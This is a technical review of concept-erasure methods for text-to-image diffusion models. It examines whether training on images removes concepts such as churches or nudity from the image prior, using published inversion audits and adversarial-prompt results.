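Every attack described here reached the model as text or a learned substitute for text, even when the attacker began with pictures, and generation always started from random noise. The threat model in *SafeGen* includes only prompts. The paper's largest test began with 56,000 pornographic pictures, but a captioning model turned them into words first. Concept Inversion compresses what it learns from unsafe pictures into a text token. Co-Erasing was tested with its image branch removed.

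The experiments are good evidence that training on images can help a model resist reworded and optimized prompts. People often take them to show more broadly that the model can no longer draw the concept, whatever the input. The papers encourage this reading; Park and colleagues, for example, describe DUO as removing visual features directly from the model.

There is some reason to expect the resistance to carry over to tests that start from a partly noised image, because DUO trains the denoiser on noisy pictures of the concept. There is less reason to expect it for inverted latents, because DUO adds fresh random noise to each training picture and never trains on a latent computed to reproduce one. Its preservation term also favors leaving the denoiser's response to pure noise unchanged.

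Park and colleagues warn that DUO may be vulnerable to new attacks, which is more cautious than their description of the method suggests. They recommend combining it with filtered training data or safety checkers. For open models, they advise applying it before releasing the weights.

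## Whether these objectives change the image prior or only the answer to a prompt

A denoiser can receive the same noisy church picture with different text. With the prompt "church" it predicts $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_f)$, and with the null prompt it predicts $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)$. *Conditional erasure* changes the prediction under the concept's name, while *null-prompt erasure* changes the prediction under the null prompt, and with it the image prior. The claim that training on pictures removes the look of a concept, whatever the prompt, is a claim of something like null-prompt erasure. The text that the denoiser receives with the training pictures shows whether a method's loss targets this kind of erasure, though the loss can't prove that it happens.

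### Which text goes with the pictures

The table lists the text condition for each method on Stable Diffusion. It includes SafeGen and task vectors for contrast because both use an empty prompt.

| Method | Pictures in the forgetting step | Text the denoiser receives with them | Does the forgetting step train the null prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Amnesia | Surrogate images | The concept's name | No |
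| SalUn | Pictures of the concept | The concept's name, and another prompt to compute the target | No |
| EraseDiff | Pictures of the concept | The concept's name, and another prompt to compute the target | No |
| Scissorhands | Pictures of the concept | Their labels, presumably prompts that name the concept | Apparently not |
| Gradient ascent | Pictures of the concept | The prompts that came with the pictures | Apparently not |
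| Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO) | Pairs with and without the concept | Not stated | Possibly |
| SafeGen | Pictures of the concept and covered versions | The empty prompt | Yes |
| Task vectors | Pictures of the concept | The empty prompt | Yes |

Selective Amnesia's objective targets only the answer to a prompt, since every term that involves an image also involves a label. The surrogate images are paired with the name to forget. For nudity, Heng and Soh drew that name at random from four words during training.

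Fan and colleagues give three versions of SalUn's objective. Their prose and formula differ on the pictures, and their pseudocode gives the concept's pictures a different label. All three versions use the concept's name or some other prompt, and none trains the null-prompt term, even though the paper's background section includes it in the guidance formula.

EraseDiff follows the same pattern. To erase nudity, Wu and colleagues paired the pictures with words such as "naked". Scissorhands is harder to place because Wu and Harandi describe their method for any labeled data, including data for classifiers. In Stable Diffusion, the natural counterpart of a label is the caption.

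DUO's paper makes the strongest claim to changing more than the model's response to a prompt. Park and colleagues write their loss without any text condition, but Stable Diffusion's denoiser always takes some text input, even if it's only the encoding of an empty string, and they don't say what they used. If it was the empty string, DUO trains the null-prompt prediction directly. If it was a word like "naked", DUO is a conditional method that leaves the cross-attention layers unchanged. Their experiments don't distinguish these possibilities, because all the attacks go through the text input.

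Park and colleagues list Selective Amnesia with ESD and UCE among methods that rely on prompts during training and are therefore vulnerable to adversarial prompts. So even the main proponents of unlearning from images don't think that training on images is enough to avoid this vulnerability. I think the table supports them, because most of the methods in it use images to change what a prompt does.

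### What a loss under the name leaves free

A network flexible enough to choose its prediction for each prompt separately could minimize Selective Amnesia's surrogate term by drawing ordinary middle-aged men for "Brad Pitt" and changing nothing else. The other two terms would favor this solution, because the quadratic penalty discourages unnecessary changes to the weights and the replay term trains the model to keep drawing what it used to draw for 5,000 random prompts. If someone erases "church" and one of the replayed pictures is a village with a steeple, replay would train the model to keep drawing the steeple. The image prior includes such prompts, so the replay term protects the concept.

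SalUn and EraseDiff train the denoiser on noisy pictures of the concept, but this may change the image prior less than it seems to. The target is usually the network's own prediction for the same noisy picture under another prompt. When there is little noise, that prediction is probably close to the true noise even with the wrong prompt, so matching it does little to stop the model from restoring the picture. At higher noise levels, where the prompt matters more, matching the prediction does change the outcome, but only for the prompt that names the concept.

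Selective Amnesia's theorem has the same limit, because it covers only a picture's likelihood under the names to forget. The overall likelihood also depends on every other prompt:

$$p(x\mid\theta)=\phi_f\,\mathbb{E}_{p_f(c)}\big[p(x\mid\theta,c)\big]+\phi_r\,\mathbb{E}_{p_r(c)}\big[p(x\mid\theta,c)\big],$$

where $\phi_f$ is the share of prompts that name the concept, $\phi_r$ is the share that don't, and $p_r(c)$ is the distribution over the prompts to keep. The theorem places no bound on the right-hand term.

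Heng and Soh assume that the labels to forget and the labels to keep are disjoint, but the pictures for those labels can still overlap. This hardly matters with the ten classes of CIFAR-10, since only the airplane label should produce airplanes. Pictures for different captions overlap much more, since a wedding, a village and a Christmas card can all include a church.

Suppose half of a typical church picture's overall likelihood comes from prompts that say "church" and half from prompts that don't. Perfect remapping removes the first half, so the picture becomes half as likely overall. This holds however different the surrogate images are from churches, even though the picture's likelihood under prompts that say "church" can fall as low as we like.

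Even this calculation overstates how much the method changes the image prior, because it assumes that the model's predictions are consistent with one another. If they were, changing what "church" means would also change the overall distribution of images. But Stable Diffusion doesn't compute its null-prompt prediction by averaging over prompts. It learned that prediction by treating the null prompt as another text input, and nothing in the model keeps it consistent with the predictions for other prompts.

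### How the change can spread anyway

In a real network, the same weights produce the predictions under "church" and under the null prompt, so training one will usually change the other somewhat.

How far the change spreads depends partly on which layers the method trains. Convolution and self-attention layers process the image under every prompt, so training them is more likely to affect the null-prompt prediction. Training only the cross-attention layers makes it easier for the network to change its output only when the prompt names the concept. But this can still alter the null-prompt prediction, because the encoding of the empty string also passes through cross-attention. Training the other layers may also change the output only when the name is present, because the text has already influenced the features that reach most of those layers.

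Heng and Soh, following the ESD paper, use the confusing term "unconditional" for the layers outside cross-attention. The term describes which weights can change, so training only these layers doesn't mean training the unconditional prediction. When Heng and Soh erase nudity this way, the denoiser still receives the word "nudity" or one of the other three words.

ESD allows a fairly clean comparison because its two variants share a loss but train different layers. ESD-x trains only cross-attention, and ESD-u trains the rest. Lu and colleagues tested both on ten objects and three art styles, using an ImageNet classifier for the objects and a style classifier for the art. When they attacked the models with Textual Inversion, which learns a new text embedding from pictures of the concept, the classifiers recognized the concept in 65.9 percent of pictures from ESD-x and 31.8 percent from ESD-u.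 The gap was much smaller with the adversarial prompts of UnlearnDiffAtk, at 21.0 and 16.6 percent. Training the layers outside cross-attention clearly helps against some attacks, but these attacks work through the text input, so they don't measure the null-prompt prediction.

Dropping labels during training can also spread the change to the null prompt. Heng and Soh's CIFAR-10 model supports guidance, so they dropped the class label for 10 percent of training examples. They don't say whether they continued to do this while erasing airplanes. If they did, a tenth of the examples were unlabeled and showed either random pixels or the other nine classes, so the model would also have learned a null-prompt distribution without airplanes. An implementation detail like this could turn conditional erasure into null-prompt erasure without changing the published formula.

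The effects of cruder methods probably spread further beyond the target prompt. Gradient ascent may damage features that every prompt uses, even though its loss is conditional. Lu and colleagues found the concept in only 0.6 percent of pictures from a model trained this way after Textual Inversion. Scissorhands resets some weights outright, which affects the null prompt as much as any other. Its repair stage then trains on the retained pictures, so the null-prompt prediction may recover too.

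A method doesn't need an empty prompt for this kind of robustness either. Under the same attack, the rate was 6.2 percent for task vectors, which use an empty prompt, and 6.3 percent for STEREO, which searches for adversarial prompts and then fine-tunes the model against them. So we can't tell from a method's resistance to learned text whether it trained the null prompt, or even whether it started from pictures.

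### An example with two pictures

A toy example, with exact arithmetic rather than measurements from a real model, illustrates the difference between remapping a concept's name and removing its images from what the model can generate.

Suppose that a "picture" is a single number and that only two pictures exist, at $+2$ and $-2$, equally likely. The concept is the picture at $+2$. The denoiser sees the usual noisy mixture $z_t$ and has to guess the clean value $z_0$. Call $\bar\alpha_t$ the signal share. Under the null prompt, the best guess in the squared-error sense is the average of the two pictures, weighted by how well each explains the noisy value:

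$$\hat z_0=2\tanh\!\left(\frac{2\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;z_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\right).$$

With a signal share of 0.5 and a noisy value of 1.414, the picture at $+2$ produces that value with zero noise, while the picture at $-2$ would need noise four standard deviations from zero. The odds are therefore about 3,000 to 1 in favor of $+2$, and the best guess is 1.999.

Now let the signal share be 0.01 and the noisy value 0.2. The picture at $+2$ again needs no noise to produce this value, but the one at $-2$ needs only 0.4 standard deviations, which is common. The odds are 52 to 48 in favor of $+2$, so the best guess is 0.08, almost halfway between the two pictures.

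With the concept's name as the prompt, the original model's guess is $+2$ in both cases. Selective Amnesia with the other picture as its surrogate would change that guess to $-2$. If this change doesn't spread to other prompts, the null-prompt guesses stay the same. Deleting the picture at $+2$ from the prior would instead make every guess $-2$, however clearly the noisy input points to $+2$, because only the other picture remains.

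| State of the model | Prompt | Guess with signal share 0.5, value 1.414 | Guess with signal share 0.01, value 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Concept's name | 2 | 2 |
| Original | Null | 1.999 | 0.08 |
| Name remapped | Concept's name | −2 | −2 |
| Name remapped | Null | 1.999 | 0.08 |
| Concept deleted from the prior | Null | −2 | −2 |

The example also shows why deletion may be hard to learn. The losses measure errors in the predicted noise, not in the guessed picture. At a signal share of 0.5, moving the guess from 1.999 to $-2$ changes the noise prediction by about 4, but at a share of 0.01, moving it from 0.08 to $-2$ changes the prediction by only about 0.2. The training signal is therefore weak at high noise levels, where the model has to rely on what it learned in training. Ordinary training has the same imbalance but runs for much longer.

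DUO's preservation term trains the model to keep its old prediction at pure noise, so if it applies under the null prompt, it weakly opposes deletion. The original null-prompt guess at pure noise is 0, the average of the two pictures, and deletion would move it to $-2$. If the picture contributes 0.6 percent of its original strength at the last level, as in the schedule of Ho and colleagues, that move changes the noise prediction by only about 0.012. The term probably doesn't prevent removal by itself, though it doesn't help with it either.

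### What each view predicts when a test starts from a picture

Lu and colleagues similarly distinguish two kinds of erasure. In *guidance-based avoidance*, the model steers away from the concept when prompted for it but can still generate it, so other cues may bring it back. In *destruction-based removal*, the model gives the concept a low likelihood under any input, which should make the erasure resist more attacks but may also harm nearby concepts.

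Lu and colleagues tried to distinguish destruction from avoidance by looking at what a model generates in place of the concept as the erasure gets stronger. Gradient ascent and task vectors tended to produce one consistent replacement, while the two ESD variants produced more varied images. Lu and colleagues read this as support for their categories but concede that avoidance can also give consistent replacements. Selective Amnesia, which they didn't test, would be an example. Its surrogate images fix the replacement in advance, so by this measure it could look like destruction even if it only linked the concept's name to different images.

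Starting from a picture is a more direct test if the tester also controls the prompt. When the prompt names the concept, the model uses the prediction that erasure changed, and guidance amplifies the change. Most of these losses don't change the prediction that the model uses with the null prompt.

If image training changes the image prior, the concept should fail to return under either prompt. A model that starts from a partly noised church should turn it into something else, as the toy model does when it guesses $-2$ from a value that clearly points to $+2$. Even with the null prompt, the edited model should recover the concept much less often than the unedited model does from the same starting points.

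If the concept survives, then under the null prompt the erased model should behave much like the unedited one. It should restore a lightly noised church nearly every time and produce a church from a heavily noised one about as often as the unedited model does. When the prompt includes the concept's name, the erased model should recover the church less often, because it now associates that name with something else.

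The view that the usual test cannot tell starts from the fact that a denoiser may restore a picture without knowing the concept. Suppose the toy model has no record of either picture and knows only that pictures follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 2. Its best guess is then

$$\hat z_0=\frac{4\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;z_t}{4\bar\alpha_t+1-\bar\alpha_t}.$$

For the lightly noised input, this gives 1.6, most of the way to the concept. For the heavily noised one, it gives 0.08, the same as the original model to two decimal places. On this view, any competent denoiser, even one that has never seen a church, should show high recovery from a lightly noised picture. A single guess from a heavily noised picture isn't enough either, so the tester has to let the model finish many such pictures and count how many become churches.

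Inverted latents fall between these cases because they are fed in at the noisiest level but still encode one particular photograph. If an erased model reproduces the photograph, the concept may have survived in the prior, or the latent may have supplied it.

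## The case that the concept survives: results with inverted latents

People who think the concept survives argue that erasure mostly changes how a model responds to text, even when the training used pictures. They usually test this by starting the erased model from the inverted latent of a picture of the concept. Most of the evidence comes from three studies published between December 2024 and August 2026. Two include SalUn, EraseDiff and Scissorhands, and the third covers only text-keyed methods. None tested Selective Amnesia, DUO, SafeGen or task vectors.

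### How well image-trained models resist text attacks

These results are easier to judge when compared with attacks that use only prompts. The usual comparison is UnlearnDiffAtk, from *To Generate or Not?* (2023). It made all nine erasure methods in the *UnlearnCanvas* benchmark (2024) much less effective.

*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024), which introduced AdvUnlearn, reports how often the attack recovered a church from models that had erased the concept.

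| Model | Attack success | FID on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100% | 16.7 |
| SalUn | 62% | 17.4 |
| ESD | 60% | 21.0 |
| EraseDiff | 52% | 17.5 |
| Scissorhands | 6% | 68.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 6% | 18.1 |

SalUn and EraseDiff resisted the attack about as well as ESD did, so training on church images gave them little or no extra protection, though they did less harm to ordinary images. Scissorhands resisted far better, but its FID of 68 means it had become much worse at generating images in general, which may explain much of its resistance. AdvUnlearn, which uses no images, was as resistant as Scissorhands and did little damage.

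For nudity, SalUn had the lowest attack success rate in the comparison, but its FID was 33.6, twice that of the unedited model. The comparison left out EraseDiff and Scissorhands because their FIDs were above 100. The methods' own papers reported FIDs of 17.0 and 19.5 after erasing nudity, so the versions measured for this comparison were evidently far more damaged.

### Rebuilding a picture from its seed

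Rusanovsky and colleagues hypothesize that if a concept has been successfully erased from a model, no seed latent should be both reasonably likely and able to produce a good picture of it. They searched for such seeds in models erased with nine methods. The concepts were nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench. They tested the three image-trained methods on all of these except Van Gogh's style.

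The researchers used the erased model to invert each picture into a latent, then regenerate the picture from that latent. The prompt was the picture's caption, so the test used the predictions that erasure is meant to change. The researchers checked whether a concept classifier still recognized the concept in the output and how closely the output matched the original.

For every model, including the unedited one, the classifier found a church in 96 percent of the reconstructions and nudity in 100 percent. For parachutes, garbage trucks and tench, the image-trained models scored within four points of the unedited model, which itself scored only 78 percent on tench. The failures therefore seem to have little to do with erasure.

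Rusanovsky and colleagues used the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) to measure how closely the pictures matched, and counted 25 decibels or more as high quality. Church reconstructions averaged about 28.7 decibels for every model, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 4 percent of the brightness range. For tench, each of the eight models averaged 31.41 decibels. Most of the remaining error probably comes from the encoder and decoder, which none of these methods edits. The denoisers seem to have recovered the latents almost perfectly, whichever method was used to edit the denoisers.

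### Whether the seeds are plausible

A close reconstruction isn't enough to refute the hypothesis, because the model might need a strange seed that random sampling would never produce. Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore computed each seed's negative log-likelihood under the Gaussian noise from which generation normally starts:

$$\mathrm{NLL}(z)=\frac{k}{2}\log(2\pi)+\frac12\|z\|^2 ,$$

where $k$ is the number of values in the latent, 16,384 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The only property of the seed in this formula is its length $\|z\|$. Random noise of this size nearly always has a length close to 128 and a score close to 23,250. In a model that had erased churches, the seed for one church picture scored about 23,050, which makes it about 1 percent shorter than typical noise. By this measure it is a perfectly ordinary seed, though a latent can have a normal length and still contain patterns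 that random noise would not.

A lower score isn't necessarily better. A latent made entirely of zeros has the lowest possible score, about 15,000, but it produces a poor picture because the model never saw anything like it in training. So the researchers measure how far a set of seeds is from typical noise, and compare that distance with the distance for ordinary pictures:

$$d_{\mathcal N}(E,R)=\frac{\mathrm{EMD}\big(\mathrm{NLL}(E),\,\mathrm{NLL}(\mathcal N)\big)}{\mathrm{EMD}\big(\mathrm{NLL}(R),\,\mathrm{NLL}(\mathcal N)\big)} .$$

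$E$ is the set of seeds for pictures of the erased concept, $R$ is the set for ordinary photographs from COCO, and $\mathcal N$ is random noise. EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the amount of work needed to reshape one distribution of scores into the other. The result is the *relative distance*. A value near 1 means that the concept's seeds are about as typical as those of ordinary pictures, and successful erasure should push it much higher. In an illustration with invented distributions, the value for a well-erased concept is 43.

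The real values were nowhere near that.

| Concept | Unedited | ESD | SalUn | EraseDiff | Scissorhands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 1.37 | 1.45 | 1.39 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Church | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1.78 | 1.89 | 2.17 |
| Parachute | 2.17 | 2.43 | 1.77 | 2.04 | 2.22 |
| Garbage truck | 1.98 | 1.86 | 1.71 | 1.71 | 1.05 |
| Tench | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 1.03 |

The unedited model is the useful baseline, and it already has a relative distance of about 2 for three of the objects. ESD's 2.43 for parachutes is the highest value in the table but only slightly above the unedited model's 2.17. SalUn and EraseDiff mostly have lower values than the unedited model, whereas erasure should raise them. Scissorhands doubled the value for tench, because the seeds for tench moved away from typical noise much more than those for ordinary pictures did. That could indicate real removal, but the same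 method halved the value for garbage trucks.

Rusanovsky and colleagues interpret values below 1 as a sign that something is wrong with the model, and suggest that the erasure affected only the text. This reading can't be a general rule, because the unedited model's value for tench is 0.52.

The low relative distances for EraseDiff and Scissorhands on nudity seem to reflect general damage to the model. In the unedited model, the seeds for ordinary pictures were 210K from typical noise. That rose to 2,896K after EraseDiff and 2,603K after Scissorhands. The seeds for nude pictures also moved away, from 287K to 1,565K and 2,090K respectively, and their relative distance fell only because the seeds for ordinary pictures moved even further. General damage would also fit the FIDs above 100 reported for both methods in the AdvUnlearn paper. These two cases therefore don't show that either method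 left nudity intact in an otherwise healthy model.

SalUn shows a milder form of the same drift. After it erased the church concept, the distance rose from 414K to 568K for church pictures and from 201K to 319K for ordinary pictures.

#### A second inversion method and many seeds

Rusanovsky and colleagues repeated the nudity test on some of the models with a different inversion method. The classifier found nudity in 99 percent of the unedited model's reconstructions, 97 percent of Scissorhands' and 86 percent of SalUn's. For the text-keyed models in this test, UCE and AdvUnlearn, the figures were 98 and 99 percent. SalUn is a partial exception to the pattern, and its reconstructions were also less accurate, at 27.0 decibels compared with 30.1 for the unedited model. However, SalUn's nudity model is also worse at generating ordinary pictures.

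The researchers also found that a picture can have more than one seed. For each of five pictures per concept, they found at least ten seeds, far apart from one another, that led back to roughly the same picture. The reconstructions were less accurate than before, at about 23 decibels for churches. The classifier still detected a church in 86 percent of them for SalUn, 90 percent for EraseDiff and 94 percent for Scissorhands, compared with 88 percent for the unedited model. For tench, the rates were lower, at 50 to 58 percent for the image-trained models and 50 percent for the unedited one.

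If a picture has many seeds, a method can't erase it by finding one seed and making it produce something else. Rusanovsky and colleagues suggest that erasing a concept completely may be intractable. They leave open whether redirecting all of a picture's seeds would be enough to forget it, or whether forgetting it would even require that. Five pictures per concept is a small sample. The finding also applies to the unedited model as much as to the erased ones, so it is mainly about how diffusion models work.

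### When the original model does the inversion

In these tests, the erased model both inverted the picture and regenerated it, which may make recovery too easy. Any change that erasure made to the denoiser's predictions affects both the latent and the regeneration, and the two effects can cancel out. Weng and colleagues separated the two steps. They computed the latent with either the erased model or the original model, but always regenerated the picture from it with the erased model.

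The tests covered only ESD, UCE and Receler, which all erase a concept through its text prompt. Receler also trains against adversarial prompts. The tests used 150 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and used GroundingDINO to check the output for the erased object.

| Test | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, random seed | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
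| Null prompt, erased model inverts | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Null prompt, original model inverts | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Concept's name, erased model inverts | 57.5% | 91.2% | 59.7% |
| Concept's name, original model inverts | 39.5% | 34.7% | 28.0% |

With the null prompt, the two predictions in the guidance formula are the same, so guidance has no effect. The output then depends only on the latent and the image prior. In all but one case, the concept returned much more often under the null prompt than under its own name. We would expect this if erasure mainly changes how the model responds to the name.

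The comparison between the two inverting models is more informative. UCE edits only how the denoiser processes text and apparently leaves its null-prompt predictions almost unchanged, so UCE's null-prompt rate is practically the same whichever model computes the latent. ESD's rate drops by about 36 points when the original model computes it, so ESD must have changed the null-prompt predictions quite a bit, even though its loss doesn't target them. The drop also varies a lot between classes. ESD still produced automobiles and frogs 81 percent of the time, but trucks only 30 percent.

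It's less clear that ESD removed something specific to the concept. Any change to the denoiser could make it a poor match for a latent from another model, and the study has no comparison with pictures of other things. But if mismatch were the only problem, ESD's recovery rate should have been lower when the latents came from a different base model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. Instead it was much higher, at 89.9 percent. With latents from the same model, the rate was 90.5 percent for Receler and 78.1 percent for UCE.

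Weng and colleagues suggest that these latents fall outside the region where the erased model learned to suppress the concept. UCE's recovery rate was lower with these latents than the 95.2 percent it reached with latents from version 1.4, which contradicts their claim that recovery was consistently higher. Their explanation might work for ESD and Receler, but UCE's result looks more like a case of mismatch.

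Receler's results show most clearly that a model can resist text prompts and still produce the erased concept from inverted latents. Adversarial prompts recovered the concept in 14.8 percent of its images, about the same rate as plain prompts. The rate rose to 56.0 percent with a text embedding learned from images and to 94.4 percent with inverted latents.

Weng and colleagues also propose a defense, called IRECE, that runs during image generation. It uses attention maps to find the part of the latent that corresponds to the concept and replaces that part with fresh noise. With the null prompt and the erased model doing the inversion, IRECE reduced recovery to 35.1 percent for ESD, 54.4 percent for UCE and 42.2 percent for Receler. Much of the recovery must therefore have depended on information in that part of the latent. IRECE doesn't change the weights, so anyone who has the model can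 skip it.

None of the three studies ran the original-model version of the test on SalUn, EraseDiff or Scissorhands. That version would help show how far training on images changes the null-prompt predictions.

### Image-trained and text-keyed models in the same audit

*TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison, auditing twelve erasure methods with text-free inversion. It inverts a picture of the concept and then regenerates it, using the null prompt for both steps, so the concept's name is never used. It also includes a constraint meant to rule out reconstructions that even a network with random weights could produce.

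The object test used 50 pictures each of churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench, all generated by the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. A ResNet-50 classifier scored the results, and the table averages the rates across the four objects. UnlearnDiffAtk was the strongest text attack on average.

| Method | Training signal | Text-free audit | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | Pictures | 82.5% | 49% |
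| EraseDiff | Pictures | 84.5% | 43.5% |
| Scissorhands | Pictures | 86% | 10% |
| ESD | Name | 78% | 50.5% |
| SPM | Name | 86.5% | 89% |
| AdvUnlearn | Name | 85% | 8.5% |
| STEREO | Name | 72.5% | 6% |

SalUn, EraseDiff and Scissorhands, the three methods that train on pictures, all have higher rates overall in the audit than ESD and STEREO. If training on pictures removed concepts from the image prior, their rates should be lower than those of the other methods. For church alone, the rates were 90 percent for SalUn, 94 percent for EraseDiff and 90 percent for Scissorhands, compared with 90 percent for ESD and 78 percent for STEREO.

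The audit table has no row for the unedited model. The closest substitute is AdvUnlearn, which in its standard form retrains only the text encoder and leaves the denoiser unchanged. Its rate of 85 percent is practically the same as the rates for the three image-trained methods. It is an imperfect control because the null prompt also passes through the retrained encoder.

Scissorhands has the biggest gap of the three image-trained methods, with the text attack recovering the objects 10 percent of the time and the audit 86 percent. People who believe that the concept survives would say that Scissorhands stopped text from producing the concept without removing it from the model. But the latents may also have supplied the objects, so part of the gap may come from the test.

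The results of text attacks vary a lot between objects. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered parachutes from SalUn 80 percent of the time but tench only 12 percent. For EraseDiff, the rates were 76 and 2 percent. The audit recovered parachutes 90 percent of the time from both methods, and tench 72 percent of the time from SalUn and 78 percent from EraseDiff. A method can therefore look excellent or poor against text attacks depending on the object tested, while the audit's rates are high for all the objects.

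#### How much depends on the inversion method

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) presented an earlier version of the audit in *TINA*. *TINA* recovered tench more often than a general-purpose inversion method that also used no text: 72 percent against 30 for SalUn, 68 against 26 for EraseDiff, 78 against 34 for Scissorhands and 70 against 24 for ESD. Both methods were tested on the same models, so a low recovery rate may just mean that the inversion was not good enough.

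Some of these rates changed by up to ten points in the newer audit. EraseDiff rose to 78 percent and ESD fell to 64 percent, which reversed their order. With only 50 pictures per object, differences of this size between methods aren't reliable, and the safer conclusion is that all of the rates are high.

The earlier paper also tried Concept Inversion, which learns text embeddings. The method recovered tench from SalUn 58 percent of the time, from EraseDiff 34 percent and from ESD 40 percent, but never from Scissorhands. Against SalUn, it did much better than UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches over ordinary words.

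#### Nudity, styles and people

SalUn does better on nudity than on objects. In the newer audit, NudeNet detected nudity in 73.7 percent of SalUn's reconstructions, the lowest rate among the eight methods tested. The rate was 86.4 percent for ESD, 92.4 percent for AdvUnlearn and 97.5 percent for STEREO. SalUn's rate in the earlier audit was 71.1 percent, and it was also the weakest at rebuilding nude pictures in the second inversion test by Rusanovsky and colleagues.

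This result is the best evidence from inverted latents that training on pictures can change more than a model's response to the prompt. The evidence is modest, since the model still reproduced nearly three quarters of the test pictures. General damage could also explain the result, given how much SalUn's nudity model had degraded on ordinary captions. The audit didn't test EraseDiff or Scissorhands on nudity.

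SalUn resisted text-based attacks much better than ESD did. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity 13.4 percent of the time from SalUn and 76.1 percent from ESD, and learned embeddings recovered it 2.8 percent of the time from SalUn and 74.7 percent from ESD. These tests alone would suggest that SalUn had almost completely removed nudity.

The closest thing to a test of Selective Amnesia on Van Gogh's style is a test of the method from *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, which also teaches the model to associate a name with other images. The audit recovered the style in 72 percent of cases, according to a classifier trained on paintings, and UnlearnDiffAtk recovered it in 77 percent. For ESD, the rates were 60 percent with the audit and 32 percent with UnlearnDiffAtk. Rusanovsky and colleagues found the same detection rate, 88 percent, for both erasure methods and the unedited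 model.

The celebrity tests covered only ESD and STEREO. After erasure with STEREO, the GIPHY detector never recognized Taylor Swift, Elon Musk or Adam Lambert in pictures produced by any of five text attacks. In the audit, it recognized them in 94, 46 and 64 percent of the reconstructions, respectively. STEREO's rates for style and for Musk, both 46 percent, are the lowest in the audit, so training against adversarial text may have changed more than the model's response to text. However, STEREO's rate for nudity was one of the highest.

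Xiang and colleagues also tested one newer model, PixArt, which uses a transformer in place of Stable Diffusion's U-shaped network. After ESD erased parachutes from PixArt, plain prompts produced none, but the audit recovered them from 42 of 50 pictures. The results are therefore less likely to be peculiar to Stable Diffusion 1.4, at least for text-keyed erasure.

#### Signs inside the network

High recovery rates might only mean that the latent supplied the picture, so Xiang and colleagues also looked inside the denoiser. In models from which ESD had erased one of the four objects, they compared the seed latents with the activity those latents produced in a middle layer. The activity formed four clear clusters, one for each object, although the latents themselves showed little grouping by object. The researchers say this is consistent with the latents activating concept-related representations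 that survived erasure.

It is consistent with that, but each object also had its own erased model, so differences between the models could explain some of the separation. The analysis doesn't compare these results with seeds for objects that a model hadn't erased, and it doesn't include image-trained models.

### Recovery from random noise

If the concept survives, it should sometimes appear without a latent computed from a picture. *To Generate or Not?* mentions that changing the random seed could also bypass erasure. *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (2026) finds that a model erased with ESD or Receler may suppress the concept when it starts from one sample of noise but generate it when it starts from another. A test that always starts from the same noise can therefore miss failures. The paper's method searches for noise that brings the concept back and uses it to strengthen the erasure.

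Generating a church from random noise is clearer evidence that the concept survives than reconstructing one, because random noise contains no church. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) also recovered objects and nudity from random noise, but they added signals from the original model that may have supplied the concept. Both papers report these recoveries for text-keyed methods. For SalUn, EraseDiff and Scissorhands, the evidence that concepts survive comes from the text attacks.

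## The case that rebuilding a supplied image proves little

In an inversion test, the tester gives the model a picture of a church and, if a church comes out, counts it as a sign that the model can still draw churches. The objection is that the church came from the picture. This objection has mathematical support that applies to any denoiser, even one that has learned nothing.

### Why exact inversion returns the picture

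*Public Diffusion Models, Private Images* (2026) describes DDIM as turning generation into an ordinary differential equation. Such an equation gives a direction at every point, so a path can be followed forward or backward no matter what rule sets the directions.

With finite steps, simple algebra gives the same result. An exact inversion step looks for a latent $z_t$ that satisfies

$$z_t = a_t\,z_{t-1} + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c),$$

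where $a_t$ and $b_t$ depend only on the noise schedule. The sampling step from before can be rearranged as

$$z_{t-1} = \frac{z_t - b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)}{a_t}.$$

Substituting the first equation into the second cancels the network's prediction, so the sampler returns the same $z_{t-1}$ that the inversion started from. Repeating this at every level recovers the original image. This works whatever the network predicts, provided that inversion and sampling use the same network and the same text, and that the first equation has a solution. A solution exists if the steps are small and the network's output changes smoothly.

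A denoiser that always predicts zero noise can perfectly reconstruct a supplied image of a church, although it could never generate an image from random noise. Inversion with this denoiser only scales down the latent's values, so the "seed" is a faint copy of the church, and sampling scales the values back up.

Inversion is only approximate in practice, and *Public Diffusion Models, Private Images* notes that going from image to noise and going from noise to image are not strictly reversible. The accuracy of the reconstruction depends largely on how smoothly the model's predictions change between noise levels. Having learned about churches may help keep those changes smooth, but it may not be necessary.

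The argument fits the tench results of Rusanovsky and colleagues, where the unedited model and all the erased ones reconstructed images equally well on average. It doesn't apply to the test in which Weng and colleagues inverted with the original model and regenerated with the erased one, because the two models' predictions don't cancel.

### A network that has learned nothing

To test the objection, Xiang and colleagues replaced Stable Diffusion's denoiser with a network of the same kind with random weights, then ran the inversion test on it with the null prompt. The table gives the share of 50 pictures per concept in which a detector still found the concept, using a painting-style classifier for Van Gogh and the GIPHY detector for Taylor Swift. Lower LPIPS means a closer match to the supplied picture.

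| Inversion method, on the random network | Van Gogh: recovery | Van Gogh: LPIPS | Swift: recovery | Swift: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DDIM inversion | 48% | 0.396 | 86% | 0.286 |
| Refined for accuracy | 60% | 0.361 | 88% | 0.245 |
| Refined, starting from a partly noised picture | 28% | 0.482 | 60% | 0.484 |
| The same, with a check on the latent's size | 0% | 0.651 | 0% | 0.749 |

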